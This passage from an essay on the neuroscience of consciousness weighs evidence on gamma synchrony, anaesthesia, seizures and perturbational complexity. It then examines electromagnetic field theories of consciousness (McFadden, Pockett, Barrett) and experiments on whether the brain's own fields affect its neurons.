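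A defender of rhythm theories can reply that what counts is communication at gamma frequencies, and that local waves may continue after it stops. Imas, Ropella and colleagues (2005), in *Volatile anesthetics disrupt frontal-posterior recurrent information transfer at gamma frequencies in rat*, tested this in six rats. They flashed a light 60 times at five-second intervals while recording from the visual, parietal and frontal cortex, then raised the dose of halothane or isoflurane. Their measure was transfer entropy, which says how much the past of signal A helps to predict signal B beyond what B's own past already tells us:

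TE(A→B) = H(B next | B past) − H(B next | B past, A past)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. If two areas merely oscillate alike and A adds nothing to the prediction, the value is zero.

When the rats were conscious, transfer entropy was balanced between signals travelling forwards from the visual cortex and signals travelling back to it. At doses that caused unconsciousness, it rose in both directions at 30 Hz and fell in both at 50 Hz. The fall was steeper for feedback, especially from the frontal cortex to the back of the brain. Averaging over the whole gamma band could have hidden these changes. The steeper fall in feedback fits the idea that feedback is important for consciousness, although transfer entropy can't prove that one area influences another, since a third might drive both.

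Later work made a similar distinction within the gamma band. Hudetz, Vizuete and Pillay (2011), in *Differential Effects of Isoflurane on High-Frequency and Low-Frequency γ Oscillations*, note that several experiments had found gamma preserved under anaesthesia. They measured gamma in rats without a visual stimulus. According to *Medial Septum Modulates Consciousness and Psychosis-Related Behaviors Through Hippocampal Gamma Activity*, power at 70 to 140 Hz fell in Hudetz and colleagues' rats once the isoflurane concentration passed 0.4%. Other rat experiments found that coherence above 85 Hz between cortical areas is also lower in sleep and anaesthesia than in waking.

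These frequencies are far from Llinás's 40 Hz, and the loss of high-gamma power may only mean that anaesthetised neurons fire less.

Ketamine makes people unresponsive at high doses, and near those doses it raises gamma power in the hippocampus of mice. This may not be another counterexample, because people who come round from ketamine often describe vivid dreams and may have been conscious while unresponsive. Unresponsiveness is a poor test of unconsciousness. Patients under most other anaesthetics might also have had experiences that they couldn't express and later forgot.

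### When too many neurons fire together

A child having an absence seizure stops in the middle of what they are doing, stares for several seconds and then carries on, usually without knowing that anything happened. During the seizure, the EEG shows large waves about three times a second over both hemispheres. Cortical and thalamic neurons alternate between firing together and falling silent together, through much the same circuit that produces the rhythms of sleep. Awareness is lost or badly impaired while synchrony is far above normal, so widespread synchrony can't by itself make a brain conscious.

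Tonic–clonic (convulsive) seizures are a harder case than a 3 Hz rhythm for the view that only fast synchrony matters for consciousness, because gamma activity and neuronal firing increase over wide areas while the person is deeply unconscious. *Distinct signatures of loss of consciousness* used electrodes inside the head to compare seizures that stay in one part of the brain but impair awareness with seizures that spread and become tonic–clonic. People whose seizures went on to spread lost consciousness more deeply even before the convulsions became general, so general convulsions don't explain the whole difference.

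In the minutes after a convulsion, the jerking has stopped but the person is still unconscious. In three people with electrode grids on the brain, synchrony in both the beta and gamma bands was more widespread during this period than when they were awake, and two of the three also had more gamma power. The sample is small, and synchrony in noise-like activity may not mean a coordinated rhythm. Still, this is probably the most direct evidence that widespread gamma synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness, a question the experiments with unseen words had left open.

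Seizures also show why researchers shouldn't equate consciousness with responding. *Neural signatures of unresponsiveness vs unconsciousness during epileptic seizures* compared what seven patients remembered experiencing with how they had behaved, using 15 reports collected within half an hour of a seizure. Unresponsiveness was associated with more slow-wave activity in the frontal lobe. A patient who stares and doesn't answer may still be having experiences, and a rhythm that disappears when patients stop answering might only be needed for answering.

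### Waking an anaesthetised animal

If the central thalamus keeps the cortex in a conscious state, stimulating it should restore consciousness. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues tested this in macaques under continuous anaesthesia by sending pulses into the central lateral nucleus, one of the regions from which Llinás's nonspecific loop arises. Pulses at 50 Hz made the monkeys show signs of waking, such as opening their eyes and moving, and brought cortical activity closer to its waking pattern. Pulses at 10 or 200 Hz had less effect, as did stimulation outside the nucleus.

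A gamma-frequency current of 50 Hz may wake a monkey just by restoring the normal output of central thalamic neurons, some of which fire at around that rate in waking, so the result doesn't necessarily support rhythm theories. André Bastos and colleagues (2021) woke macaques from propofol anaesthesia by stimulating the central thalamus at 180 Hz. The two groups used different electrodes, targets and drugs, so we can't compare the frequencies directly, but the brain apparently doesn't need pulses in the gamma band to wake up.

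Both experiments also changed much more than a rhythm. Under propofol, the neurons in Bastos's monkeys fired less, and their spikes came in clumps separated by silences, timed by a slow oscillation of about 1 Hz. Stimulation broke up the slow oscillation, raised the firing rate and restored coordination between areas at higher frequencies. Any of these changes might have woken the animals. A cleaner test would give one group of monkeys regular pulses and another irregular pulses at the same average rate. If only the regular pulses woke the animals, that would be evidence that the rhythm itself mattered.

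In *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, Pal, Li and colleagues (2020) woke rats that were still inhaling the anaesthetic sevoflurane by infusing carbachol, which mimics acetylcholine, into the prefrontal cortex. Gamma connectivity between cortical areas at 85 to 155 Hz had dropped under sevoflurane, as expected, but it stayed low in the waking rats and recovered only when the gas stopped. The drop seems to have been caused by the drug, not by unconsciousness. This is a problem for the earlier evidence on high gamma, because anaesthetics normally change gamma connectivity and consciousness together. The rats righted themselves and moved around, so they were very probably conscious, but they couldn't report it. Electrodes at five cortical sites could have missed finer synchrony.

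### The gamma surge in dying brains

In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues stopped the hearts of anaesthetised rats. About ten seconds later, as brain activity was collapsing, they recorded up to 20 seconds of highly coherent activity, mostly near 40 Hz and stronger in some respects than in waking. In 2023 Gang Xu, Borjigin and colleagues looked for similar activity in four comatose patients whose families had agreed to withdraw life support. Gamma power surged in two of them within seconds of the ventilator being removed, grew as oxygen ran low and stopped after about five minutes. Xu and colleagues suggested that a dying brain might briefly become conscious, which could explain near-death experiences.

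Christof Koch, in a commentary, suspected that the surge came from muscle activity or a seizure. Both patients had a history of seizures, although neither had an obvious one in the final hour, and Xu's group had tried to rule out muscle contamination. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience* accepts that the surge is real brain activity but places its source in the amygdala, a structure below the cortex. The signal would then spread passively to the scalp, without the cortex oscillating at all.

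Identifying the source of the gamma surge wouldn't show whether the patients experienced anything, because all four died and none could report it. Inferring consciousness from the surge assumes that gamma indicates consciousness, which is the claim in dispute, and seizures give a clear reason to doubt it. Drugs that bring on similar experiences don't help much either, because visual inspection of EEGs under ketamine shows mainly slow waves, whereas computer analysis also finds more gamma.

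### From synchrony to complexity

A fully synchronous brain has very few possible states. Ten areas that can each be active or quiet independently have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combined states. If all ten are synchronised, only two remain, so the information the whole can carry drops from 10 bits to 1. Complete independence is no better a candidate for consciousness, since ten areas that don't affect one another are more like ten separate systems. Many researchers therefore look for activity that is both integrated, meaning that the parts affect one another, and differentiated, meaning that the whole can take on many different patterns. Koch et al. (2016), in *Neural correlates of consciousness*, consider measures of these two properties more promising than some earlier markers, which they say "proved illusory".

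The perturbational complexity index, which Marcello Massimini's group developed, turns this idea into a test. It works as follows:

1. A magnetic coil on the scalp gives the cortex a brief pulse, and an EEG records the response. The researchers repeat this many times and average the results.
2. They estimate where in the cortex the response arose, and mark each place at each moment as 1 if the activity was significantly above baseline and 0 if it wasn't.
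3. A compression algorithm counts how many distinct patterns it needs to describe the resulting table of 0s and 1s.

If the table has L entries, the algorithm finds c patterns and H is the entropy of the 0s and 1s (at most 1 bit per entry), then:

PCI = c·log₂(L) / (L·H)

For instance, if a table has 10,000 entries and a fifth of them are 1s, H is about 0.72. If the algorithm needs 300 patterns, the index is about 0.55. If it needs only 100, the index is about 0.18. A response that stays close to the coil or is the same everywhere compresses well and scores low. Random noise doesn't raise the score much, because the researchers average the response to the pulse over many trials.

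In the first major study, in 2013, waking people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 and people in deep sleep between 0.18 and 0.28. Scores were also low under propofol, but they were high in REM sleep and under ketamine, when people can't respond but often report dreams afterwards. A later study set a cut-off of 0.31, which separated conscious from unconscious conditions in all 150 people used to calibrate it. Of 38 brain-injured patients who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. So did 9 of 43 patients who showed no such signs, some of whom may have been conscious without being able to show it.

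This is a better record than any measure of gamma has, though the calibration relied on people's reports and so shares their weaknesses. The complexity of the spontaneous EEG is a simpler measure that needs no pulse, but it is less reliable. In Pal and colleagues' carbachol experiments, it rose when the drug was delivered to the parietal cortex, even though the rats stayed unconscious.

### A rhythm theory that fits the evidence

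Llinás's theory is easiest to defend without the claim that 40 Hz activity marks consciousness. It would then hold that a brain is conscious only while its thalamocortical loops prevent cortical neurons from falling silent together and let distant areas synchronise briefly, in combinations that keep changing. Deep sleep doesn't meet this condition because the silences cut off each exchange between areas, and seizures don't because too many areas synchronise at once. Dreaming does, although the senses are mostly shut out. An anaesthetised rat can have strong local gamma without meeting it. Brief synchrony fits this version of the theory but is a problem for the claim that a continuous 40 Hz rhythm holds experience together. *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?* objects that global gamma synchrony stops while people are still aware of what they are looking at.

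Two findings still fit poorly. Pal's rats woke without recovering their gamma connectivity, so any synchrony that consciousness depends on would have to be at another frequency or on a finer scale. Slow waves also don't always bring silence. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have very large slow waves while awake and plainly conscious. In 2020 Joel Frohlich and colleagues found that these children's EEGs were still more complex during waking than during sleep.

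The restated theory is also a weaker argument against conscious chips. A computational functionalist can accept nearly all of it and say that changing patterns of influence between brain areas are the brain's computation as seen from outside. Brain-equivalent software would reproduce those patterns among its variables, even if nothing in the chip oscillated. To resist this, a defender of rhythms would need a case in which the physical rhythm changed, and experience with it, while the patterns of influence stayed the same. Sleep, anaesthetics and seizures don't provide one, because they all alter both the rhythm and the patterns of influence.

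## How could an electromagnetic field be conscious?

Software could reproduce the changing patterns of influence between brain areas, but it would not generate the electromagnetic field those areas produce in a living brain. If experience belongs to that field, an ordinary chip running the software might not be conscious. Synchrony would matter under a field theory because neurons that fire in step generate a much stronger field than neurons that don't.

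The idea is older than the research on gamma rhythms. McFadden (2023), in *Consciousness*, traces it to the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who argued that the wholes people perceive must correspond to some kind of field. The philosopher Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet later proposed conscious fields too, but denied that physics already knew of them. In separate books published in 2000, McFadden and Pockett proposed that the conscious field is the ordinary electromagnetic field. Jones, in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, says that fields appeal partly because the brain's circuits process colours and other sensations in much the same way, yet the sensations feel very different. *The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) found 21 field theories in a structured search.

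### How the cemi theory works

McFadden holds that the brain computes in two ways. Signals that travel along axons and across synapses do most of the work, without any experience. A small part of the activity also gets into the field, and there it becomes conscious. The process is a loop:

1. Neurons that fire in step write to the field, because their contributions add up. Neurons that fire out of step largely cancel one another.
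2. The field combines the new contributions with one another and with whatever was already there.
3. Neurons close to their firing threshold read the result through voltage-gated ion channels, pores in the membrane that open or close as the voltage across it changes.
4. Those neurons influence what the person says and does, and their firing feeds the next round.

*Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (McFadden, 2025) gives the example of three neurons, A, B and C, each with its own output. If they fire out of step, their fields cancel, the outputs depend only on the wiring, and the action is unconscious. If they fire in step, a net field combines all three signals and nudges the outputs, and the person experiences the action as willed. In a real brain the fields would cancel only partially, so unsynchronised neurons should still contribute faintly to the net field.

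Neurons that fire in synchrony can still represent different things. A cell that responds to red and a cell that responds to middle C are in different parts of the cortex, so they affect the electromagnetic field in different places.

McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, explains the second step by comparing it with a logic gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The inputs may have changed by the time the output appears, so the gate combines information over time but may never hold all of it at once. In the field version, each of two transmitters either oscillates or does not, and a receiver responds if the field around it is strong enough. Suppose each active transmitter adds 1 unit at the receiver. A receiver with a threshold of 1.5 units then computes AND, and one with a threshold of 0.5 computes OR. McFadden calls this an algorithm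 in space, because both inputs are present together throughout the region.

However, the field in this example only adds signals together. The receiver's threshold turns the sum into a decision, and neurons also apply a threshold to the sum of their synaptic inputs. The field is also less widely available than the comparison suggests. McFadden estimates that a single neuron's firing noticeably disturbs the field over only about 80 micrometres, a region of at most about 200 neurons. The field of a dipole falls with the cube of distance, so 100 times further away it is a million times weaker. Information in the field can therefore cross the brain only if relays of synchronised neurons keep renewing it.

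For the third step, McFadden points out that a change of less than a millivolt across the membrane can alter a neuron's firing, and that one extra open channel may be enough to make a cell fire if it is already close to its threshold. In the 2025 paper he suggests HCN2, which is common in the human brain, as a candidate channel. In fruit flies, a related channel adjusts how strongly taste neurons respond to one another's fields, and the human version can replace it.

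McFadden has worked hardest to defend the third step. In 2002 he argued that synchrony strengthens the field's effects by locking them in phase, but the evidence that the field affects neurons at all was indirect. *The CEMI Field Theory Closing the Loop* (McFadden, 2013) concedes that a conscious field would be a "ghost in the machine" without such an effect, and cites newer experiments in which the field seems to draw neurons into synchronous networks. Each neuron that joins strengthens the field, which could then draw in more neurons. McFadden thinks this feedback explains why a stimulus that gradually gets stronger enters awareness suddenly.

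### Unconscious skills and single thoughts

According to McFadden, evolution separated conscious from unconscious processing. Where the field's influence helped an animal, natural selection favoured neurons sensitive to it. Where the field interfered, selection favoured neurons that stayed far from their firing threshold, had better insulated axons or fired out of step, and these circuits became the unconscious mind. Learning can move a skill from the conscious circuits to the unconscious ones. When someone starts to learn the piano, the field slightly influences the neurons that control the fingers. Neurons that repeatedly fire together form stronger connections, so the wiring eventually produces the right movements without the field. That would explain why thinking about a practised movement can spoil it.

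McFadden also uses the field to explain why people can whistle while cycling but can't do long division while chatting. He argues that separate circuits can work at the same time, but two thoughts in a single field interfere, like the waves from two stones thrown into a pond. But such waves pass through each other, and a television receiver can pick out one channel by its frequency from the many that share the same air. A single field therefore doesn't limit a mind to one thought, so the limit would have to come from the neurons that respond to the field.

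### What the cemi theory predicts

McFadden derives a number of predictions from the theory:

- Consciousness should follow synchrony more closely than firing rates.
- Shifting the relative timing of neurons' spikes, without changing how many there are, should switch a person between the two readings of an ambiguous picture, such as the one that looks like either a vase or two faces.
- An external field that matches the brain's own in strength and structure but has the opposite phase should weaken conscious control of behaviour. The size of the effect would measure how much control there was.
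- Suitably shaped radio or microwave fields should strengthen or weaken the movement that normally follows the P300, a voltage wave linked to evaluating a stimulus.
- External fields should disrupt the learning of a skill but not a skill already learned.
- People who control devices through their EEG should feel that they will what the device does.
- Computers whose parts ignore one another's fields will never be conscious.

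For the first, McFadden cites an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. The spiking of neurons in the early visual areas V1 and V2 did not follow what the monkeys saw, but the strength of the local field potential between about 9 and 30 Hz did. This fits the theory, but the local field potential mostly reflects synaptic input, and V1 receives input from higher areas whose spikes may follow perception. McFadden's claim that synchronous firing is the most reliable correlate of consciousness is too strong, because experiments have often failed to find synchronous firing when people were plainly aware.

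Several of the other predictions don't distinguish his theory from its rivals. Spikes that coincide also have a stronger effect through synapses, so anyone who thinks synchrony matters would expect a change in timing to change perception. A person could feel in control of a device whether it recorded fields or spikes. McFadden counts experiments with magnetic pulses as support for the prediction about learning, but a strong pulse makes neurons fire directly, which could disturb learning on any theory. The opposite-phase experiment is better because it targets the field, but a positive result would show only that the field helps to control behaviour, and a field could do that without being conscious.

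### Pockett's layered patterns

For McFadden, experience is what information in the field feels like from the inside. Pockett thinks information cannot be an experience because it is abstract, in the way that Dante's *Inferno* is distinct from any printed copy. She holds that a sensation is a pattern in the field, extended in space and time. In *The Nature of Consciousness*, she assembled evidence that waking, sleep and dreaming, and particular smells, sounds and sights, correlate with identifiable electromagnetic patterns.

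Much brain activity produces field patterns without experience. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, proposed that conscious patterns have a particular three-dimensional shape. The blog Conscious Entities, in its *Archive for December, 2012* (2012), describes this shape as a stack of four regions, which from top to bottom are negative, positive, neutral and positive.

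This shape might come from the wiring of the cortex. The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down, and signals from the senses arrive mainly in layer 4. Many cells there have dendrites that point in all directions, so their fields cancel. Signals that return from other areas arrive in layer 1, at the tips of the parallel dendrites of pyramidal cells, and create a negative sink there with a positive source lower down. Pockett concludes that the returning signals produce a conscious field and the first pass through the cortex does not. This would explain why experience lags a stimulus by 80 milliseconds or more. It would also explain why a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex 100 milliseconds after a picture appears can leave people able to guess what the picture was even though they report seeing nothing.

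Sensations of the same kind, such as two different colours, would differ in how the pattern varies sideways across the cortex. Pockett cites recordings by Walter Freeman and colleagues, who found that the spatial pattern over an animal's sensory cortex depended on whether a stimulus signalled a mild shock to the cheek. The pattern therefore reflected what the stimulus meant to the animal, not just its physical properties.

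Pockett's theory relies on slow potentials, so the failures of gamma matter less to it than to Llinás's theory. But deep sleep also produces large slow fields, so her theory has to distinguish it from consciousness by the layered shape of the field. *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness* draws seven predictions from this shape, and Pockett considers four already confirmed. Her claim about layer 4 has a difficulty, though. Physiologists often locate that layer by the current sink that appears there soon after a flash of light, so the first pass does leave an electrical trace.

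Pockett and McFadden also disagree about whether the conscious field influences behaviour. McFadden classes Pockett's theory as one on which it does not. The neurons that generate the field would then produce a person's words, and the experience would play no part. If an experimenter could cancel the field of someone in pain without affecting the neurons, the person would still say that it hurt. This is hard to believe, and it makes the theory hard to test. Pockett calls computational theories unscientific because nobody could find out whether a machine was conscious. But her own theory has a similar problem, because if the field has no effect on speech, no report can show that experience belongs to the field and not to the neurons.

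### Barrett's integrated fields

*An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics* (Barrett, 2014) starts from a problem in integrated information theory, which the Cogitate study tested. The theory equates consciousness with information that belongs to a system whether or not anyone is observing it, but to calculate the amount, someone has to divide the system into separate units.

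Barrett's example is a photodiode, a component that detects light. If an observer treats it as having two states, on and off, it generates 1 bit of information. But each state also excludes a vast number of other arrangements of the field in and around the wire, so an observer who described the field would get a different figure. If the amount of consciousness is a fact about the photodiode, it can't depend on how an observer describes the photodiode.

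Barrett proposes that consciousness arises from integrated information in fundamental fields, meaning fields that are not composed of anything simpler. He thinks only the electromagnetic field can support complex consciousness. The strong and weak nuclear forces barely reach beyond an atom's nucleus, and gravity only attracts, so it can't build complicated structures by itself. The proposal lacks a formula for measuring integrated information in a field, because existing measures require separate units and a field is continuous. Barrett suggests that a measure based on thermodynamic entropy might work, but until someone finds one, the theory can't be used to calculate how conscious anything is.

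Barrett also objects to the earlier field theories of Libet, Pockett and McFadden. He says they imply that if a surgeon cut all the outgoing connections from a slab of cortex that was generating an experience, the person could still report the experience, because the slab's field would spread to the rest of the brain. He argues that neurons generate the field, so cutting their connections would change both the field and the experience.

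The reply is right that the field depends on the neurons, but cutting only the outgoing fibres might at first change activity inside the slab very little. Distance is a more serious problem, since the slab's field would be far too weak to reach the speech areas. The 2020 version of McFadden's theory avoids this objection because, in it, information travels far only through relays of connected neurons. An isolated slab could then at most influence cells just across the cut, so the field would need the wiring to affect almost anything a person reports.

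### Other field theories

The neurophysiologist E. Roy John published a theory at about the same time as McFadden and Pockett. It identifies experience with a resonating field that arises when activity in many brain areas becomes coherent and departs from its random background.

Andrew and Alexander Fingelkurts link simple features of experience to brief fields produced by local groups of neurons. When several of these fields synchronise, they form a larger pattern, which corresponds to a complex object or thought. They propose that the structure of the field matches the structure of the experience at each level.

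Hales and Ericson identify the basis of experience with the whole electromagnetic system of brain tissue, from its atoms upwards. They don't say which part of the system is conscious. They argue that every existing theory already picks out some part of it, whether the theory is about workspaces, loops or information.

Tam Hunt and Jonathan Schooler's general resonance theory holds that fields are probably the seat of consciousness and that resonance joins them. Hunt, Jones and colleagues explain in *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (2024) that small conscious units combine into a larger one when their fields are coupled, and that the slowest rhythm they share determines how far the larger unit extends.

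### Which fields are conscious?

Electromagnetic fields surround toasters, phones and power lines, which hardly anyone thinks are conscious. McFadden answers that only some fields are conscious, just as only some matter is alive. In his view, a conscious field must be complex enough to encode a thought and able to communicate it, which in our case means affecting the muscles.

The second condition is doubtful. A dreamer's muscles are largely paralysed, and many dreams are probably never reported, but dreams are still experiences. McFadden sometimes writes of what makes a field "reportably conscious". Reportability would be a reasonable test for finding consciousness, but we can't use it to determine which unreported fields lack consciousness.

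The first condition also matters more than McFadden acknowledges. He says his theory has an advantage over rivals with arbitrary thresholds because it relies on a measurable quantity, the strength of the disturbances that can alter firing. But a seizure produces very strong fields while the patient is unconscious. McFadden replies that the seizure's regular waves carry almost no information, which fits the evidence on complexity. If so, the threshold for consciousness depends on information as well as strength, and he doesn't say how much information is enough.

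His comparison with life creates a further problem. Matter is alive because of what it does, such as taking in energy and repairing itself. If fields are conscious because of what they do, a computational functionalist will ask why something other than a field couldn't do the same.

Pockett's answer is more precise, because a toaster's field presumably lacks the layered shape. But a stack of charged plates could have it, and if the sideways pattern were right too, her theory implies the plates would have a sensation. She doesn't explain why a field with this shape should feel like something when fields with other shapes don't.

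Barrett accepts that tiny amounts of consciousness may exist wherever a field integrates information, even around a single electron. He doesn't see this as a problem, since our own consciousness is the only kind we can check a theory against. His view avoids drawing an arbitrary line between conscious and unconscious fields, but without a formula for the amount of consciousness, it can't explain why a sleeping brain has so much less than a waking one.

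Most matter isn't conscious, and much of what neurons do is unconscious, so a theory that places experience in neurons, like one that places it in fields, needs a criterion that separates the conscious cases from the unconscious ones.

### Is a field a rival to a neuron?

The membrane of a resting neuron has about 70 millivolts across a thickness of about 7 nanometres, which is an electric field of:

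0.07 V / 0.000000007 m = 10 million volts per metre

The fields in McFadden's theory spread through the fluid between cells and have a strength of a few volts per metre. The strongest fields in the brain are part of its neurons, and they control the channels that produce every spike. In this sense, the brain's "wired" signalling depends on fields as much as the "wireless" signalling McFadden proposes.

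Hales and Ericson go further, arguing that brain tissue is a field object at every scale, because electrons and nuclei fill less than one part in 15,000 of an atom and electromagnetic fields hold atoms and molecules together. Hunt and colleagues conclude that most physicalist theories of consciousness are really field theories. This seems true but unhelpful. Computers and rocks are field objects in the same way, so the conclusion doesn't explain what makes a brain different.

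McFadden draws a sharper contrast between neurons and the conscious field, comparing neurons to the matter in Einstein's equation E = mc² and the field to the energy. He calls his view "physicalist, though not materialist". Pockett likewise divides physical things into matter and fields. She thinks this removes the feeling that experience couldn't be physical, because a field is a different kind of thing from matter.

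The contrast isn't clean, because neurons and fields both have energy, and the equation relates energy to mass but doesn't divide things into two kinds. Barrett notes that in modern physics each type of matter particle is a ripple in its own field, and McFadden himself says that matter particles are oscillations of fields. McFadden also mistakenly argues that only massless particles can spread information widely, because a photon has no de Broglie wavelength, or an infinite one. The de Broglie wavelength is Planck's constant divided by momentum, and photons have momentum. This mistake doesn't refute the theory, since classical physics already implies that the field at one point depends on many sources at once.

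Pockett's argument is weak for a different reason. Knowing a field's strength at every point doesn't explain why it feels like red any better than knowing which neurons fired does.

McFadden's best argument for treating the field as a candidate separate from the neurons is that the field can stay the same while the neurons' activity changes. Many arrangements of current produce the same field, so he reasons that the EEG could track consciousness reliably only if the field itself mattered. Otherwise, unconscious activity could produce the same field, making the EEG a less reliable guide to consciousness. He also cites Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller, who found that the neurons holding an item in working memory varied from trial to trial while the electric field stayed stable.

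But a living brain may not often use the other arrangements that could produce the same field. The EEG is also not such a reliable guide to consciousness, since children with Angelman syndrome have huge slow waves while wide awake. The result on working memory is what one would expect from any quantity that sums over many cells, just as a country's average income changes less from year to year than a typical household's, so it doesn't show that the field itself has any effect.

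The remaining claim is that the weak field shared by many cells matters to experience in a way that the strong fields inside their membranes don't. No physical boundary separates the two, so McFadden's theory requires the shared field to have some effect of its own on what neurons do.

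## Do the brain's own electric fields affect its neurons?

For decades most neuroscientists assumed that the brain's electric fields did not affect its neurons, partly because of experiments from the 1950s. The experiments tested a field theory by the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who proposed that when someone sees a shape, steady electric currents spread through the visual cortex in a corresponding pattern. If he was right, diverting the currents should distort what a person or animal sees.

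### Gold, wire and mica in the visual cortex

Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tried to disrupt the electric fields in monkeys' visual cortex in 1951. Gold conducts electricity about a hundred million times better than brain tissue, so a piece of gold touching the cortex should act as a short circuit and even out the voltage along its length. The researchers laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and pushed gold pins into that of another. Both monkeys could still tell apart patterns they had learned to distinguish before the operation.

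In a more drastic experiment in 1955, Roger Sperry, Nancy Miner and Ronald Myers made many cuts through the visual cortex of cats and implanted pieces of tantalum wire in it. Sperry and Miner also inserted plates of mica, an insulator, which should block currents instead of short-circuiting them as the wire should. The cats lost little of their learned ability to make difficult distinctions between shapes. Lashley and Sperry both concluded that currents spreading through the cortex do not explain how animals perceive shapes.

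The anaesthesia researcher MacIver (2022), in *Consciousness and inward electromagnetic field interactions*, thinks that neuroscientists read too much into these results. Because the skull strongly resists current, he expects most of it to flow inwards. He proposes that the important fields overlap near the centre of the brain, where foil on the surface would hardly disturb them. This doesn't account for the pins, wires and plates, which were inside the cortex. The fields are also probably not strongest at the centre, because a field weakens quickly with distance from the cells that produce it. MacIver points out that deep electrodes record signals as large as those at the surface, but deep structures have active neurons of their own, which could produce those signals.

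A better reason for caution about the metal is that steady current can pass from salty fluid into gold only through chemical reactions at the surface, and the brain's small voltages barely drive these. Charge soon builds up at the surface and the current nearly stops. Tantalum passes even less steady current because it grows a thin insulating film. The steady currents in Köhler's theory may therefore have flowed around the metal much as they would around mica. The mica plates and the cuts are better evidence against his theory, although each affected only a small part of the cortex.

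These experiments are also a poor test of McFadden's theory, because he proposes that the field matters most while an animal is learning a skill, and Lashley's monkeys and Sperry's cats had already mastered theirs. A fairer test would have been to insert the metal or mica before training and measure whether the animals learned more slowly.

### What a weak field can do to a neuron

The neurophysiologist Angélique Arvanitaki coined the word "ephapse" in the 1940s for a place where two neurons touch and affect each other electrically without a synapse. Researchers now also use "ephaptic coupling" for field effects between neurons that don't touch.

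The membrane voltage is the difference between the voltages inside and outside the cell, so a change in the outside voltage alters it even if no channel opens. If a neuron 1 millimetre long lies along a field of 1 volt per metre (V/m), or 1 millivolt (mV) per millimetre, the fluid at one end is 1 mV more positive than the fluid at the other. The inside of the cell conducts well, so its voltage varies less along its length. As a result, one end of the membrane moves up to 0.5 mV towards its firing threshold, and the other end moves up to 0.5 mV away from it. The field has little effect on a neuron lying across it, because the outside voltage is almost the same at both ends.

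The fields that brain activity produces are usually weaker than 5 V/m. Anastassiou and colleagues (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, measured how fields of this size affect single neurons. They placed up to 12 fine glass pipettes inside and just outside neurons in slices of cortex from rats about two weeks old. Drugs blocked the synapses, the usual route for signals between neurons. One pipette, 50 to 150 micrometres from a cell, supplied an alternating current to produce a field like the brain's own.

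A field of about 3 V/m is too weak to make a resting neuron fire. It changed the membrane voltage of the cell body by about 0.16 mV, less than 1% of the roughly 25 mV needed to reach the firing threshold from rest. The neuron's own random voltage fluctuations are larger, at 0.2 to 0.4 mV even without synaptic input.

It can change when an active neuron fires, though. Suppose synaptic input is raising a cell's voltage by 10 mV over 100 milliseconds, or 0.1 mV per millisecond. If the field adds 0.5 mV, the cell reaches threshold earlier by:

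0.5 mV ÷ 0.1 mV per ms = 5 ms

With the 0.16 mV the researchers measured, the shift is about 1.6 milliseconds. *The goo that binds us*, which defends a field theory, gives 1 to 3 milliseconds for fields of 1 to 5 V/m. The shift is smaller when the input is stronger. For example, an extra 0.5 mV makes a cell that climbs 10 mV in 10 milliseconds fire only half a millisecond earlier. Weak fields should therefore matter most to neurons that approach their threshold slowly.

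Anastassiou and colleagues tested this by injecting current into 25 cells so that they fired two to four times a second. The field changed the timing of the spikes but not their number. The researchers measured the change by averaging arrows, as in the phase-locking value, with each arrow pointing to the field's phase at one spike. At 1 Hz, the length of the average arrow rose from 0.046 in a field of about 0.7 V/m to 0.145 in a field of about 6 V/m. The effect is real, and four neighbouring cells showed it together, but most spikes were still spread across the whole cycle.

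The effect depended strongly on frequency. At 1 Hz, a field of 0.74 V/m was enough to change spike timing detectably, but at 30 Hz only the strongest field tested, 5.58 V/m, did so. This is a difficulty for any theory that gives gamma fields a causal role, because gamma fields are both weaker and less effective than slow ones. The neurons were most sensitive to slow waves of about 1 Hz, which are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia. The brain's fields may therefore influence its neurons most when a person is least likely to be conscious. McFadden can reply that slow waves carry too little information to be experiences, but he still needs fields to have an effect in a waking brain, and the slice results make that harder to show.

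Blocking the synapses also made the experiment less like a living brain. It removed most of the electrical noise that would normally drown out such a small change in voltage, but also the connections through which neurons could amplify the change.

### How networks amplify a weak field

Suppose 1,000 of a neuron's inputs are active during a short period, and a field makes each of them 1% more likely to fire. The neuron then receives 10 extra inputs. If these arrive together and each raises the neuron's voltage by 0.4 mV, they add 4 mV, about 20 times what the field adds directly. These numbers are illustrative, and extra inhibition would cancel some of the gain. Weiss and Faber likewise argue in *Field effects in the CNS play functional roles* that weak fields can matter in layered tissue because the network amplifies them.

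In *Endogenous Electric Fields May Guide Neocortical Network Activity*, Fröhlich and McCormick (2010) used slices of ferret visual cortex with working synapses, in which the neurons spontaneously alternate between activity and silence, as they do in deep sleep. Constant fields of 0.5 to 4 V/m sped up the rhythm by shortening the silent periods. Alternating fields made the active periods more regular, especially when the field's frequency was close to the slice's own. The researchers also strengthened the rhythm by playing back field waveforms they had recorded from living animals.

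In their cleverest experiment, electronics monitored the slice's activity and immediately applied an electric field based on it, creating a feedback loop. When this field reinforced the one the slice would have produced, the rhythm became stronger and more regular, and when it opposed that field, the rhythm weakened. This is the closest anyone has come to the test McFadden wants, in which an experimenter cancels the brain's own field. The experiment shows that a field of natural strength can help neurons fire in sync, at least in a slice with a slow rhythm.

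However, the field came from electrodes outside the tissue and was much more uniform than the brain's own field. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, avoided this problem by applying no field. They found that the slow rhythm in one column of cortex affected the rhythm in a neighbouring column, even without synaptic connections between them. This happened only if the layers of the two columns lined up, as expected if the cells act as parallel dipoles. If a chemical leaking between the columns caused the effect, it should not depend so precisely on their alignment.

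### Activity that crosses a cut

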